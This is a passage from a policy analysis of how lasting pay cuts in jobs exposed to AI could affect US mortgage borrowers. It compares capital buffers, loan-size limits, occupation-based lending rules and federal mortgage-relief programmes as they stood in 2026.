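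A general buffer would do little for the borrowers in Hurlin and Pérignon's study. A bank that uses its own risk estimates applies the 2.5% buffer to a figure that already treats prime mortgages as safe. On the example mortgage, the buffer would add about $1,550 of capital, while the technology shock in section eight raises the requirement by about $6,300. A minimum capital requirement that does not depend on risk estimates, like the American 4% rule, protects lenders better against errors in those estimates.

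Limits on loan size work earlier, by leaving borrowers room to absorb a fall in pay or house prices. Britain restricts the share of new mortgages above 4.5 times income, and in February 2026 Australia began limiting loans of six or more times income to a fifth of banks' new lending. The United States has no general cap. In *FHA and VA foreclosures could more than double by next fall* (Sexton, 2026), Donna Schmidt, who runs a mortgage servicing firm, said that 29% of loans made since 2022 had a debt-to-income ratio of at least 50%. She called this a "front-end" ratio, which counts only housing costs, but a figure that high probably includes other debts.

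A larger down payment protects both borrowers and lenders. With 30% down, the example household could sell its home and repay its loan after a price fall of up to 22%, compared with 11% with its current down payment.

Limits on loans relative to income can shift lending toward high-income borrowers, whose jobs AI is most likely to affect. *The Anatomy of the Transmission of Macroprudential Policies* (Viral Acharya, Katharina Bergant and colleagues, 2022) examines limits that Ireland introduced in 2015. House prices rose more slowly in the hottest markets, as intended, but banks moved lending from low-income to high-income borrowers. The limits are also based on current income, so they offer less protection if that income later falls.

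Under a stricter rule, lenders would check whether the borrower could still pay after a 30% pay cut. After such a cut, the example household could afford about $1,700 a month, which supports a loan of $269,000 instead of $400,000. It would have to find another $131,000 or buy a much cheaper home. The rule would nearly eliminate the risk, but it would also greatly reduce how much people who never lose any pay could borrow.

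### Should lenders ask what borrowers do?

A lender could apply that rule only to exposed occupations. In the Sharp illustration, 85 of every 100 affected applicants would get a smaller loan, or none, because of a pay cut that never happened. Critics of using occupation have a strong case, because lenders have no repayment records showing that AI exposure predicts default, and the payroll data in section two show experienced workers in exposed jobs doing fine so far. Refusing loans could also help cause the losses lenders want to avoid, by removing buyers from the cities where exposed owners may need to sell.

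American law would allow much of this. The federal law against credit discrimination doesn't cover occupation (section seven), and its regulations let lenders consider how likely an applicant's income is to continue.

Refusing mortgages to workers in jobs exposed to AI could be illegal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a policy can violate the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, if it disproportionately harms a protected group without good reason, even unintentionally. More than nine in ten American secretaries and administrative assistants are women, and their work is among the most exposed to AI. A lender that refused them mortgages would need to show that its rule served a real business need, which is hard without data on defaults. Federal agencies have been moving away from enforcing this standard since 2025, but private plaintiffs and some states can still sue.

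Ignoring occupation has drawbacks too. Safer borrowers subsidise riskier ones, as section three showed, and lenders that worry about AI may rely on cruder substitutes, such as neighbourhood or employer, whose use applicants can't see or challenge.

Occupation is currently better used in stress tests and capital requirements, where the result affects the lender's whole portfolio rather than one person's application. If a bank needed $6,300 more capital for the example mortgage, and capital cost it ten percentage points a year more than deposits, it would have to recover about $630 a year. Passing that on to the borrower would raise the mortgage rate by about 0.16 percentage points. Exposed workers would probably pay about that much more, but they could still buy homes.

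Regulators would first need better data on borrowers' occupations. Anderson and Kogler found lenders' records too incomplete for their test. Every mortgage application asks for a job title, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could require lenders to record it as a standard code, and bank supervisors could ask for the same. Supervisors could also add a stress-test scenario in which unemployment recovers but displaced workers' pay doesn't. These changes would cost very little compared with the other policies here.

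### What was left in late 2026

In 2025 and 2026, the federal government made mortgage relief harder to get, mostly because some borrowers were defaulting repeatedly. The changes matter most for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which make up more than 40% of late mortgages.

During the pandemic, FHA relied heavily on the partial claim, which moves missed payments into an interest-free second loan from the government, due when the owner sells or refinances. More than a million borrowers received one, according to a draft letter from FHA (2025). The partial claim is meant to help borrowers through a temporary hardship, but some used it several times. To protect the insurance fund, FHA (2025) ended the pandemic options on September 30, 2025 and limited borrowers to one permanent form of relief every 24 months. Borrowers must now make three monthly trial payments before any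 permanent change. Under FHA's *Updates to Loss Mitigation Requirements* (2026), failing to accept a trial plan three times has counted as failure since September at the latest, and servicers can start foreclosure without reviewing repeated requests from borrowers whose circumstances haven't changed.

Schmidt told Sexton that about 60% of borrowers at the servicers her firm works with failed their first trial plans, and that the rate later fell to 40% to 50%. Many of them had defaulted repeatedly before, so these rates are weak evidence of how an office worker with a first default would do. The 24-month limit could still hurt such a worker. Someone who modified a loan after moving to a lower-paid job, and was laid off a year later, would have to wait another year for more permanent help.

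FHA does have one option for borrowers who can't return to their old payment without changing the loan. Its Payment Supplement uses partial-claim money to lower payments for up to three years, after which the full payment returns. FHA announced in 2025 that it was reviewing whether to keep the Payment Supplement. In July 2026 it proposed a way to advance missed payments without creating a second loan (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

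Veterans have less protection against a lasting loss. A programme that bought troubled loans guaranteed by the Department of Veterans Affairs and lowered their rates ended in 2025. Borrowers can use its replacement, a partial claim, only once. Schmidt describes borrowers with 4% loans receiving modifications at 7.125% and paying nearly double. On the same balance and term, the payment would rise by about 41%, a large increase for a household that has just lost income.

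Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept the more useful tools but tightened access to them. Servicers now grant forbearance in steps of one to three months, and Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2026-02* (2026) describes extensions beyond 12 months only for disasters. Fannie Mae won't modify a loan that has already been modified three times, and a borrower who fails a trial modification has to wait a year before trying again. Nolo's *About Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Flex Modification Program* explains that borrowers also need a stable income to qualify. The income requirement suits people who have found lower-paid work but excludes those still looking for a job.

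State unemployment benefits vary widely. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but about a dozen have cut that maximum. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks when its unemployment rate is low. That total of $3,300 would cover the example household's mortgage for less than six weeks. Washington State would pay the same household about $29,000, enough for nearly a year of mortgage payments. The wage insurance programme for people displaced by trade stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, when Congress let it lapse.

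Foreclosures are already rising from a low level. The property data firm ATTOM counted 227,548 homes with foreclosure filings in the first half of 2026, up 21% from a year earlier, according to Sexton. The end of pandemic relief probably explains much of this increase, and AI probably explains little.

The table lists what each policy can do about a lasting fall in pay.

| Policy | Type of loss covered | Evidence | Who pays |
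|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Temporary, after a layoff | Disputed: 13% less layoff-related delinquency per $3,600 of benefits, or about 5% on Kessler's correction | Employers, and federal taxpayers in deep recessions |
| Forbearance | Temporary | Worked in 2020–21, when jobs returned; delays default by one to three years in the example | Lenders and guarantors, in lost interest; borrowers still owe the debt |
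| Interest-rate cuts | Temporary, or lasting for those who refinance | Halving payments cut delinquency by more than half | Savers and bond investors |
| Loan modification | Lasting, in part | Strong: a 1% lower payment cut defaults by about 1% | Borrowers, through a longer loan; lenders and guarantors |
| Wage insurance | Lasting, but only for two years | Strong but narrow: over $18,000 more earned in four years | Taxpayers, who recovered the cost in the programme studied |
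| Mortgages tied to the economy | Temporary; lasting only if tied to pay in an occupation | Models only | Lenders, and taxpayers if lenders fail |
| Capital buffers | Either, for lenders only | Spanish banks with more provisions lent more in the crisis | Bank shareholders and, in part, borrowers |
| Loan-size limits | Either, by leaving room for a loss | Slowed Irish house prices but moved credit to high earners | Buyers who must borrow less |
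| Stress tests that include occupation | Lasting, for lenders only | One French test on invented loans | Lenders, and exposed borrowers through slightly higher rates |
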